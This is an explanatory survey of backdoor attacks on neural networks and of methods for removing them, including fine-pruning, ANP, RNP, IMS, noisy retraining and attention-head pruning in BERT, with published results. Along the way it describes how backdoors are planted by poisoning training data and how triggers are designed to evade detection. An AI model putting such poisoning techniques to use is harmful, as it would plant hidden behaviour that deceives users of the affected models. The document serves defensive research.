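# Removing backdoors from a neural network by retraining, distillation, model disagreement and fine-pruning

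## What a backdoor is and how a repair is judged

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a particular trigger. An attacker chooses the trigger, which might be a sticker on a road sign, a pattern of pixels or a phrase, and the output it produces. On all other inputs, the network works about as well as one without a backdoor. Research on the problem dates from 2017 and has concentrated on networks that classify images. Training a network takes a lot of data and expensive hardware, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a trained network from a public repository. In both cases, a stranger controls what the network learns and could add a backdoor. The user, who doesn't know whether the network has one, wants to make it safe without discarding it.

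### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained networks to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. The target class, the label the attacker wants, was "speed limit". There was one network for each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and these networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On signs without a sticker, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. When Gu and his co-authors put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

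An image network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is its activation. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so many neurons output exactly zero on any given image. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron "dormant" on an input when its activation is zero and "active" when it is above zero. Most layers are convolutional, meaning they slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. The last layer produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

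Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in the weights would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A higher rate moves the weights further from their current values, which matters a good deal when the aim is to remove something the network has learned.

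This procedure does not distinguish correct labels from deliberately false ones, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In the stop-sign case, the attacker adds stickered copies of training images with the label "speed limit", and the loss falls as the network learns to link the sticker with that label, along with everything else. The attack can work with few poisoned images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images and got the label they wanted more than 90% of the time. The attack required no knowledge of the network's design or the rest of the training data.

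A malicious trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume an attacker who controls the entire training process and can poison any amount of data, change the training settings, or set the network's weights by hand. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 published defences, also lists malicious code in the training software as a way to insert a backdoor. However the backdoor is inserted, the network has enough spare capacity for a second task. In one traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. Fine-pruning builds on this observation by removing the neurons least active on clean inputs, then training the remaining network a little further.

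### Why ordinary testing misses it

A careful user tests a new network on held-out images and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. Those images carry no trigger, so the test measures only the behaviour the attacker preserved. Gu and colleagues tested 90 backdoors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each made the network read one digit as another when a single corner pixel was lit. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some backdoors it fell slightly. To catch a backdoor by testing, the user would have to guess the trigger, and the possible triggers are practically unlimited.

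A backdoor can also survive when a network is adapted to a new task. Gu and his co-authors took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker. A network adapted in the same way from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

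### What the defender has to work with

*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of defender that the repair methods assume. The defender has full access to the network's weights and can run the network, remove parts of it or train it further. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled images that the attacker has not touched. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and cannot be sure that a backdoor exists. Once the network is in use, the defender can also watch the inputs that arrive, some of which may carry the trigger.

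"Small" usually means about 5% of the original training set, which *TARE* (2026) treats as the field's standard. For CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images. The number per class can be much lower, as in the face-recognition task in *NNoculation*, which has 1,283 people and nine clean images of each.

The defender could discard the network and train a new one on the clean set, but Veldanda and colleagues report that this lowers accuracy on the face data by 17%. They assume that the defender has limited data but set no limit on computing power. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the computation required and deployment constraints, as well as missing training data, among the reasons retraining from scratch may be impractical. The suspicious network is therefore valuable to the defender even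 though it cannot be trusted, because it retains what it learned from a large dataset that the defender will never see.

A defender who holds the poisoned training data is generally in a better position than one who has only the finished network, because they can search the data for bad examples before training on it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried a very simple version of this search. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples, ran it over 50,000 training images of which 100 were poisoned, and looked at the images with the highest loss. Around 20 of the poisoned images were among the first 300, and many were plainly mislabelled. The defender can then delete what the search finds and train a new network on the rest. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from an already trained network, as do the methods that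 remove a backdoor by pruning, retraining and distillation.

### Three numbers, and why the usual two are not enough

A repair should stop the trigger from working without changing how the network handles other inputs. Researchers usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

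Including test images that truly belong to the target class inflates the attack success rate. If the target class is "speed limit", a network with no backdoor will correctly give that label to a photograph of a real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it. Turner and colleagues therefore count only test images whose true label is not the target. With ten equally common classes, including the target class would give a network with no backdoor and perfect accuracy an attack success rate of 10%.

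Papers leave out robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label, more often than the other two measures. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences, reports all three. Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, since no image can get both the attacker's label and its true one. They often add up to less, because a network can also give a third label.

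In a constructed example, a defender tries two different repairs on a classifier that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign. The defender has 1,000 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the target class.

| | Target class | True label | Some other label | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 970 | 20 | 10 | 97% | 2% |
| Repair A | 30 | 920 | 50 | 3% | 92% |
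| Repair B | 30 | 550 | 420 | 3% | 55% |

The repairs are equally good when judged by attack success rate, but under repair B the network gives 420 of the 1,000 images a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. These errors still matter. If a car's network labels a stickered stop sign "no overtaking", the car fails to stop even though the attacker no longer controls the label.

Combined scores can have the same flaw. BackdoorBench's "defense effectiveness rate" is the drop in attack success rate, minus the drop in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two. If either rate rises instead, its drop counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If both repairs in the example lower clean accuracy by two points, both score 0.96. Wu and colleagues therefore add a "robust improvement rate", which replaces the drop in attack success rate with the gain in robust accuracy. Repair A then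 scores 0.94 and repair B about 0.76.

The robust accuracy a repair should reach depends on the trigger and the task. A sticker hides part of the sign, and in Gu and colleagues' experiments the yellow square lowered even the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A repair that reached 82% on signs with the square would therefore have recovered nearly all the accuracy it could.

The number of classes seems to matter too. Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered images given neither the attacker's label nor the true one grew with the number of classes across four datasets: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), the German traffic-sign set GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They conclude that the true label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Low accuracy on ordinary images explains part of the pattern, since their standard network classifies only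 57.81% of ordinary Tiny ImageNet images correctly and could hardly do better with a trigger added. Low accuracy cannot explain the result on GTSRB, where the unrecovered share is larger than on CIFAR-10 even though ordinary accuracy is higher, at 98.11%.

Clean accuracy also has a weakness, because an average can hide a large loss in one class. Song and colleagues describe a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which gains in other classes can easily offset.

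### The attacks that serve as tests

Different triggers defeat different repairs, so a repair's result is hard to interpret without knowing which attack it was tested against. The oldest test is the fixed patch of BadNets, a sticker or a small square of pixels in the corner that looks the same in every image. A blended trigger, introduced by Chen and colleagues, is a faint second picture or pattern laid over the whole image.

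Image warping bends the picture very slightly and adds nothing to it. In an inspection test in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), people misjudged 28.0% of the images when warping was the trigger, and no more than 7.7% for any of the older triggers tested. Warping is hard to see but not invisible, since people still recognised about 61% of the warped images as altered.

An input-specific trigger is a pattern that changes from one image to the next. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) designed such triggers so that a pattern made for one image would not work on another. When they applied patterns to images they weren't made for, the networks still gave the correct label for 88% to 97% of images, depending on the dataset. This is a problem for any defence that searches for a single pattern that works on every image.

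Other tests vary the labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides attacks into dirty-label ones, in which poisoned training images carry a false label chosen by the attacker, and clean-label ones, in which the labels are correct. A person checking the data for a clean-label attack would see, for example, slightly odd pictures of birds, all labelled "bird". In all-to-all relabelling, the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so the network classifies a marked 3 as a 4 and a marked 4 as a 5. Because this attack has no single target class, a defence that looks for one suspiciously common label will not detect it.

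An attacker can also plant several triggers in one network. Veldanda and colleagues built face-recognition networks with lipstick, highlighted eyebrows and sunglasses as triggers. In one version, all three make the network identify the wearer as the same person, and in another, each trigger produces a different person. They also tested an object classifier whose backdoor needs both a red square and a yellow triangle, and a traffic-sign network whose trigger is a photo filter that changes the colouring of the whole picture.

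### How the methods fit together

Pruning, retraining and distillation (training a new network to imitate an existing one) each produce a second network, in which the trigger should work less well than in the original. The defender can keep both networks and run them on the same images. They should mostly agree on ordinary images, so an image on which they disagree may well contain the trigger. Collecting these images gives the defender examples of the trigger, which it lacked at the start. After labeling them correctly, the defender can use them for another round of retraining.

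## Pruning idle neurons, then fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues found neurons in a traffic-sign network that respond only to a sticker, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't search for these neurons directly, but can use the clean set to find neurons that stay idle on ordinary images. The backdoor neurons should be among them, and fine-pruning relies on this.

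### The procedure

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, because removing neurons there changes the network's behaviour more than removing them earlier. Pruning a "neuron" in this layer means removing a whole channel. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean set through the suspicious network and record each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
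2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, working upwards from the least active neuron, until accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.
5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images, at a low learning rate.

In a hypothetical layer of 100 channels, 70 respond to hardly anything, 8 respond only to the trigger and 22 respond to ordinary features. Pruning the first 70 changes neither clean accuracy nor attack success. Pruning the next 8 removes the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Each channel pruned after that lowers accuracy, which soon reaches the threshold where pruning stops. Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in all three networks they tested. Attack success stayed high until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, then dropped sharply.

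The defender can't see the drop in attack success, so they prune until accuracy falls to a set threshold, assuming the backdoor has been disabled by then. When Liu and colleagues stopped at an accuracy loss of about four points, pruning alone had lowered attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss the backdoor

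Fine-tuning on clean images trains the network on correct labels, but gradient descent barely changes a neuron that those images never activate.

A ReLU neuron with weights w and constant b turns an input x into the output h = max(0, w·x + b). If w·x + b is negative, a tiny change to w or b leaves the output at zero and the loss unchanged, so the gradients for w and b are zero. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer have gradients proportional to h, which are also zero. If the neuron is dormant on every clean image, training on clean images has no direct effect on its incoming or outgoing weights, and the neuron can still respond to a triggered image as it did before. In practice, many backdoor neurons are only nearly dormant, and their gradients are small.

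Pruning addresses this problem by removing the neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the accuracy lost in pruning. It also helps when a backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour. Clean images activate these neurons, so pruning by activation doesn't remove them, but fine-tuning can change them.

Fine-tuning can fail for this reason, but it may still remove the backdoor. Training also changes the earlier layers, which can alter the inputs to a dormant neuron, and it changes the other neurons whose outputs compete with the backdoor's.

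### The 2018 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the combination on three attacks. In the face network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one target person. In the speech network, a noise pattern made it report each spoken digit as the next one up. In the traffic-sign network, a Post-it note made it give a wrong label, but the attack didn't aim for any specific one.

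| Network | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The speech result is the strongest evidence for combining the two steps, since pruning alone left an attack success rate of 13% and fine-tuning alone left 43.5%. The face result gives no reason to prefer the combination, because fine-tuning removed that backdoor without pruning.

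For the traffic-sign attack, Liu and colleagues defined attack success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on stickered signs to accuracy on clean signs. The 28.8% therefore means that the repaired network classified about 62% of stickered signs correctly, up from under 1%. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor. By the same formula, even the honestly trained network in the BadNets experiments would have an "attack success" of about 9% on signs with the yellow sticker. But much of the 28.8% probably comes from a surviving backdoor.

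These were good results in 2018, but they cover three networks, each with one kind of trigger. All three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues stated that the method might not work on other designs.

### Testing how sensitive each neuron is

Low activation is a crude sign of a backdoor, because many idle neurons are harmless and some backdoor neurons aren't idle. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a more direct sign. They kept the images unchanged and perturbed the network, multiplying each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. They chose the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most reduced accuracy on clean images.

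Backdoored networks failed more easily than an ordinary one under the same limit. They assigned most of the clean images they misclassified to the target class, even without the trigger. Wu and Wang think the disturbance activates backdoor neurons that are normally inactive on clean images. Suppose that on some clean image w·x is 1.0 and b is −1.2, so the neuron's output is zero. If the weights grow by 20% and the constant shrinks by 20%, the sum becomes 1.2 − 0.96 = 0.24, and the neuron fires.

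Their method, adversarial neuron pruning or ANP, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then looks for the masks that minimise

α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the loss on the clean set. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance within the limit, and α sets the balance between the two. A neuron that does great damage when disturbed raises the second term, so its mask tends to fall.

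All masks start at 1. In each round, the defender draws a small batch of clean images and a random disturbance, moves the disturbance one step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole expression. At the end, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and leaves the others at full strength, with no fine-tuning afterwards. The method needs little data because it learns only one mask per neuron, and ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, has only 4,810 neurons compared with about 11 million weights.

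Wu and Wang compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. Averaged over six attacks, ANP left attack success at about 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning left attack success at 21.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.00 points. It worked well against BadNets (5.34% attack success) but poorly against the blended trigger (65.39%).

Plain fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12.4%, lower than with fine-pruning, but accuracy fell by 3.53 points. Doubling the learning rate lowered attack success to about 3% and increased the accuracy loss to 7.04 points. These results count against the near-zero-gradient argument, because pruning first should have helped if fine-tuning left backdoor neurons alone. Stronger forms of fine-tuning evidently reach much of the backdoor even without pruning, at least in these networks.

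### Unlearning, then recovering

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNP, a method that finds the backdoor by first destroying the network's normal behaviour. RNP has three stages.

In the first, the defender changes the weights to raise the loss on the clean set until accuracy is close to random guessing. Clean images contain no trigger, so this mostly damages the neurons that handle ordinary features and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The process also reveals the target class, because the damaged network tends to assign that label to every clean image.

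In the second stage, the defender leaves the damaged weights unchanged and tries to restore accuracy on the same images by adjusting only a mask between 0 and 1 for each filter. In the third, the defender returns to the original, undamaged network and prunes the filters whose masks fell close to zero.

The second stage has to be coarser than the first. If the defender could adjust every weight again, training would undo the damage, and nothing would separate the backdoor neurons from the rest. Adjusting only one mask value per filter can't fully reverse the damage. Li and colleagues argue that the network must therefore reuse its backdoor neurons for ordinary features, and that this shows up as low mask values. They support this with pictures of activations in a BadNets network, where the response to the trigger fades during recovery as the response to ordinary features returns. The pictures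 are suggestive, but they come from one example and don't prove the explanation.

In one BadNets case, removing 41 neurons lowered attack success from 100% to 0.20% without much loss of clean accuracy. With 500 clean images, RNP did better than ANP on nine of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also report that ANP fails on attacks that directly shape the network's internal features. They suspect that backdoor and ordinary features are too entangled in these cases for a disturbance to separate them.

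### Masks that work in both directions

ANP and RNP each learn one mask and evaluate it by what remains after pruning. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMS, which also evaluates what the mask removes. IMS learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and keep the normal behaviour, and an inverse mask that should do the opposite.

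The mask and its inverse can share channels, because simply flipping the mask would split the network into two halves with none in common, probably leaving neither usable. Each channel has two learned numbers. A steep function pushes the first close to 0 or 1, and the result, A, determines which mask keeps the channel. The second, s, determines how far the two masks share it. The mask multiplies the channel by A + s(1 − A), and the inverse multiplies it by (1 − A) + sA. When s is 1, both multipliers are 1, so both masks keep the channel. When s is 0, one mask keeps exactly what the other removes.

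Training starts by finding the channels that matter for clean images. The network under the mask should agree with the original on those images, and the network under the inverse mask should disagree. The method then alternates between two tasks:

- It makes a stand-in for the trigger. For each clean image, it searches for a change that alters the original network's output and produces the same altered output under the inverse mask. The inverse mask has removed the channels needed for ordinary classification, so a successful change has to work through what is left, which should include the backdoor.
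- It updates both masks so that the network under the main mask gives the changed images their original labels.

Dunnett and colleagues tested this on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network design and share of poisoned training data. The medians below are for 100 clean images per class. The recovery gap measures how far a repair falls short of restoring the true labels of triggered images. Lower is better in every column.

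| Method | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| ANP | 16.7% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| RNP | 80.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| IMS | 4.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

IMS is the most effective of the four against the backdoor, but it also reduces clean accuracy the most. It is less reliable against blended triggers. The best fine-tuning method in the same tests did better than IMS on all three measures, although IMS restored more true labels when there were only two images per class.

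More surprisingly, fine-pruning has a lower median attack success than either ANP or RNP, the two methods meant to improve on it. One reason may be that RNP pruned too little, since its median accuracy loss is zero and the backdoor mostly still works. Li and colleagues had normally set the cut-off separately for each case, pruning as much as clean accuracy would allow. A cut-off that suits one network can easily prune too little from another.

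### Why the 2018 result doesn't always hold

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against pruning. A trigger-activated change is the average difference in a neuron's activation between images with the trigger and the same images without it. It would be an excellent guide to pruning, but measuring it requires the trigger.

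Iwahana and colleagues estimate it from clean images. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in the activations feeding the network's final layer that would push every clean image into that class. The backdoor has made the target class easy to reach, so its shift should be unusually small, which identifies it. They then prune the neurons that this shift changes most.

The table shows attack success rates. The two middle columns are for pruning neurons based on the estimated changes, and the last column is for ordinary fine-pruning, which ranks neurons by idleness.

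| Attack and dataset | No defence | Pruned by estimated change | Then fine-tuned | Ordinary fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37.74% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 69.89% | 97.86% | 2.11% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 100% | 0.30% | 98.81% | 100% |
| Six attacks, Tiny ImageNet (average) | 99.82% | 16.84% | 0.17% | 33.35% |

The Trojan attack here stamps a small picture of a sunflower on the image. Pruning by estimated change left its success rate at 69.89%, so a more direct ranking did not guarantee removal. The BadNets results are worse for the defender, because fine-tuning brought back the backdoor that pruning had weakened. On GTSRB, the network was nearly clean before fine-tuning. Yet on Tiny ImageNet, the same two steps removed almost all of the backdoor.

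Fine-tuning after pruning improved the result in 2018, but ordinary fine-pruning left BadNets at 100% when Iwahana and colleagues tested it. The amount of pruning could well explain the difference. They pruned a fixed 20%, while the backdoors in the 2018 networks survived until at least 68% of the last layer had been pruned. In the invented layer of 100 channels, pruning the 20 least active would remove only harmless ones.

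It can't be the whole explanation for the backdoors that came back, because pruning clearly affected those networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy under BadNets from 93.81% to 88.87%, and fine-tuning restored it to 93.66%. Most likely, pruning damaged features used by both the backdoor and ordinary classification but left enough of the backdoor for fine-tuning to repair both. The 2018 argument concerns backdoor neurons that are idle on clean images, and pruning idle neurons offers little protection when the backdoor relies on features that clean images also use.

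The networks were also different. ResNet-18 has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, so its last layers may store a backdoor differently from the older designs of 2018. But the design alone can't explain the difference, because Wu and Wang also ran fine-pruning on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 and got nearly the opposite pattern. They were left with 5.34% for BadNets and 65.39% for the blended trigger, compared with 100% and 13.96% for Iwahana and colleagues. The two groups used different trigger pictures and different amounts of clean data, 500 images against 2,500.

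Neither study varied these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain. One test would be to run fine-pruning on the 2025 networks with the 2018 stopping rule, pruning until clean accuracy drops. Until someone does that, the 2018 figures are best taken as what fine-pruning can achieve under favourable conditions. ANP also seems sensitive to its setup. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang used it to reduce the blended trigger's attack success rate to 0.46%, but with Iwahana and colleagues' own settings the rate was still 91.12%.

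Iwahana and colleagues preferred fine-tuning without pruning. They trained the network to keep the correct label even after the shift towards the target class. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 2.43%.

### Transformers and language models

A transformer, the design behind modern language models, has no convolutional channels to remove. Its layers contain attention heads, which set how much weight each part of the input gives to every other part. Dunnett and colleagues made a first attempt to prune a transformer trained to classify images of traffic signs. Their masks removed individual entries from the list of numbers that each layer passes on. With 100 clean images per class, this left median attack success at 4.9% for BadNets but 67.3% for input-specific triggers.

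In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads in BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018. The task was SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One attack, HiddenKiller, uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, so a defender can't find it by looking for odd vocabulary.

The most successful of their six strategies against HiddenKiller ranks heads by gradient. The defender fine-tunes the suspicious network on clean sentences and measures how strongly the loss depends on one set of weights in each head. The defender then removes a few heads at a time, starting with those with the smallest gradients, until accuracy on held-out sentences falls below 85%. After restoring the most important heads from the last step, the defender removes the heads that are still pruned from the original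 suspicious network and fine-tunes it. This is similar in spirit to fine-pruning, since fine-tuning would hardly change a head with a tiny gradient on clean sentences.

Chapagain and colleagues measured the share of negative sentences that the network classified as positive. Under HiddenKiller, this was 41.73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.71% after gradient-based pruning, with almost the same clean accuracy (91.94% and 91.61%). Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate achieved most of this improvement without pruning, lowering the share to 33.35%. Its results varied between runs by more than its difference from gradient-based pruning. Against a second attack, whose trigger is a writing style such as that of the Bible, the share was 28.22% with the higher learning rate, 30.29% with gradient-based pruning, and 28.11% with the best pruning strategy, which used reinforcement learning to choose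 the heads.

It is unclear how much of the remaining 31.71% is due to the backdoor, because a network without one would also misread some negative sentences, especially after heavy rewording. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without the backdoor and put through the same defence, which would have shown how many such errors to expect. The defender in these tests also had an unusually large amount of clean data, with 60,570 training sentences, about nine-tenths of the dataset.

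## Retraining the network on clean data

In several of the pruning experiments, fine-tuning alone removed about as much of the backdoor as pruning did, and a higher learning rate removed more but lowered clean accuracy. Retraining methods leave every neuron in place. The goal is to move the weights far enough from the attacker's values to break the backdoor, without losing what the network has learned about its task.

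### Why ordinary fine-tuning stops too soon

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, θ₀, and looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the clean set:

L_clean(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of clean images, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is the loss on one image. What the defender would really like to minimise is

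L_clean(θ) − L_backdoor(θ)

where L_backdoor measures how far the network's outputs on triggered images are from the target class. It is low while the backdoor works, so the defender wants it high. Computing it requires the trigger and the target class, and the defender has neither. That leaves only the first term, on which a backdoored network already does well.

Clean images produce only small gradients if the network already classifies them correctly with high confidence. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, the gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 at 99% confidence, compared with 0.5 at 50%.

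In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with a blended trigger on 5% of the training set for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Most weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed, and the gradients on the first batch were tiny for all 512 neurons, including those that respond most to the trigger. The problem is therefore not limited to idle neurons with near-zero gradients.

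Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what happens further along the same path. They drew a straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft, and measured both losses along it:

θ_t = θ₀ + t · (θ_ft − θ₀)

For four attacks, Wei and his co-authors measured the losses along the line from the attacker's weights (t = 0) through the fine-tuned weights (t = 1). They fine-tuned on all the clean images they had so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. Between 0 and 1 the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Somewhat beyond 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

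They explain this with a standard approximation. If the attacker's training left θ₀ at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the gradient there is zero and

L_backdoor(θ_t) − L_backdoor(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2) · dᵀHd, where d = θ_ft − θ₀

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Going twice as far should quadruple the increase in backdoor loss.

This approximation is only a rough guide because it holds only close to θ₀. Where the loss surface is flat, dᵀHd is close to zero, and moving the weights further does little to remove the backdoor. The attacker's training also minimised the clean loss, so by the same reasoning, a long move in an arbitrary direction should damage the network's performance on the original task. A successful repair therefore has to move the weights far from θ₀ while using clean images to keep the network accurate.

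### Noise and a high learning rate

The first stage of NNoculation, a defence by Veldanda and colleagues, retrains the suspect network on clean images and noisy copies of them, using a higher learning rate. To make each noisy copy, the defender replaces a random share of the pixels with values drawn from a bell curve centred on mid-grey and keeps the original label.

The idea came partly from the weaknesses of an earlier defence, Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to one class. Veldanda and colleagues found that its reconstructed triggers often looked nothing like the real ones. Yet retraining with even a small piece of the trigger lowered attack success, so they hoped that random noise would reproduce some aspect of the trigger by chance. The noise should also make the network rely more on the unaltered parts of the image. They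 left out pruning because, in several of their networks, clean and triggered images activated the same neurons.

More noise and a higher learning rate generally weaken the backdoor but also lower clean accuracy. The defender can measure only the accuracy, and uses it to choose the settings:

1. Retrain a separate copy of the network for each combination of noise level (10% to 60% of pixels, in steps of 10) and learning rate (starting at the rate used in the original training and going up).
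2. Discard every copy whose clean accuracy is more than 3 points below that of the suspicious network.
3. Among the rest, keep those with the highest learning rate.
4. Among those, choose the one with the most noise.

Veldanda and colleagues publish the full results of their retraining search on a traffic-sign network whose backdoor trigger is a photo filter. Each entry gives the clean accuracy of one retrained copy in per cent.

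| Learning rate | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise | 50% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 92.55 | 93.30 | 93.39 | 92.09 | 92.46 | 93.58 |
| 0.003 | 86.79 | 88.27 | 88.46 | 90.41 | 89.02 | 88.46 |
| 0.004 | 85.30 | 87.53 | 85.30 | 86.04 | 87.06 | 88.46 |
| 0.005 | 81.86 | 80.00 | 87.72 | 81.39 | 82.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.006 | 83.90 | 81.48 | 83.72 | 82.41 | 83.62 | 84.65 |

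The suspicious network scored 91.34%, so the cut-off is 88.34%. All six copies pass at a rate of 0.001, and four pass at 0.003. At 0.004, only the copy with 60% noise passes, with 88.46%, and none pass at the two highest rates. The rule therefore selects a rate of 0.004 and 60% noise, and step 4 is not needed.

The selected setting passes by only 0.12 points. Accuracy varies erratically from one noise level to the next, so this setting could easily fail in a second run, and a rate of 0.003 with 60% noise would then be selected instead. The choice worked well in this case, with the first stage lowering attack success from 90.06% to 3.28% in the main results for this attack.

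After this stage, attack success was 0% for a handwritten-digit network, but 35.22% for a face network with a sunglasses trigger and 43.45% for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Veldanda and colleagues consider this enough to begin with, because the later stages of NNoculation need only a network that often disagrees with the suspicious one.

To separate the effects of the noise and the learning rate, they also tried each on its own. The table gives attack success.

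| Retraining | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Post-it note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 91.51% | 99.82% |
| Clean images, ordinary rate | 98.14% | 89.91% | 98.34% |
| Clean images, high rate | 75.29% | 74.49% | 36.79% |
| Noisy images, ordinary rate | 71.71% | 24.30% | 38.73% |
| Noisy images, high rate | 35.22% | 32.34% | 13.37% |

Ordinary retraining had almost no effect. Combining the two changes worked much better than either alone for the sunglasses and the Post-it note, but noise alone worked slightly better for lipstick.

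The size of the clean set also matters, but not consistently. With a quarter of the usual face images, or about two per person, the sunglasses attack still succeeded 87.37% of the time. But the Post-it attack's success rate fell to 0% with half the usual clean set and only to 13.37% with all of it. More clean data shouldn't make a repair worse, so the search most likely picked different settings each time, which would make any single figure for this stage rather uncertain.

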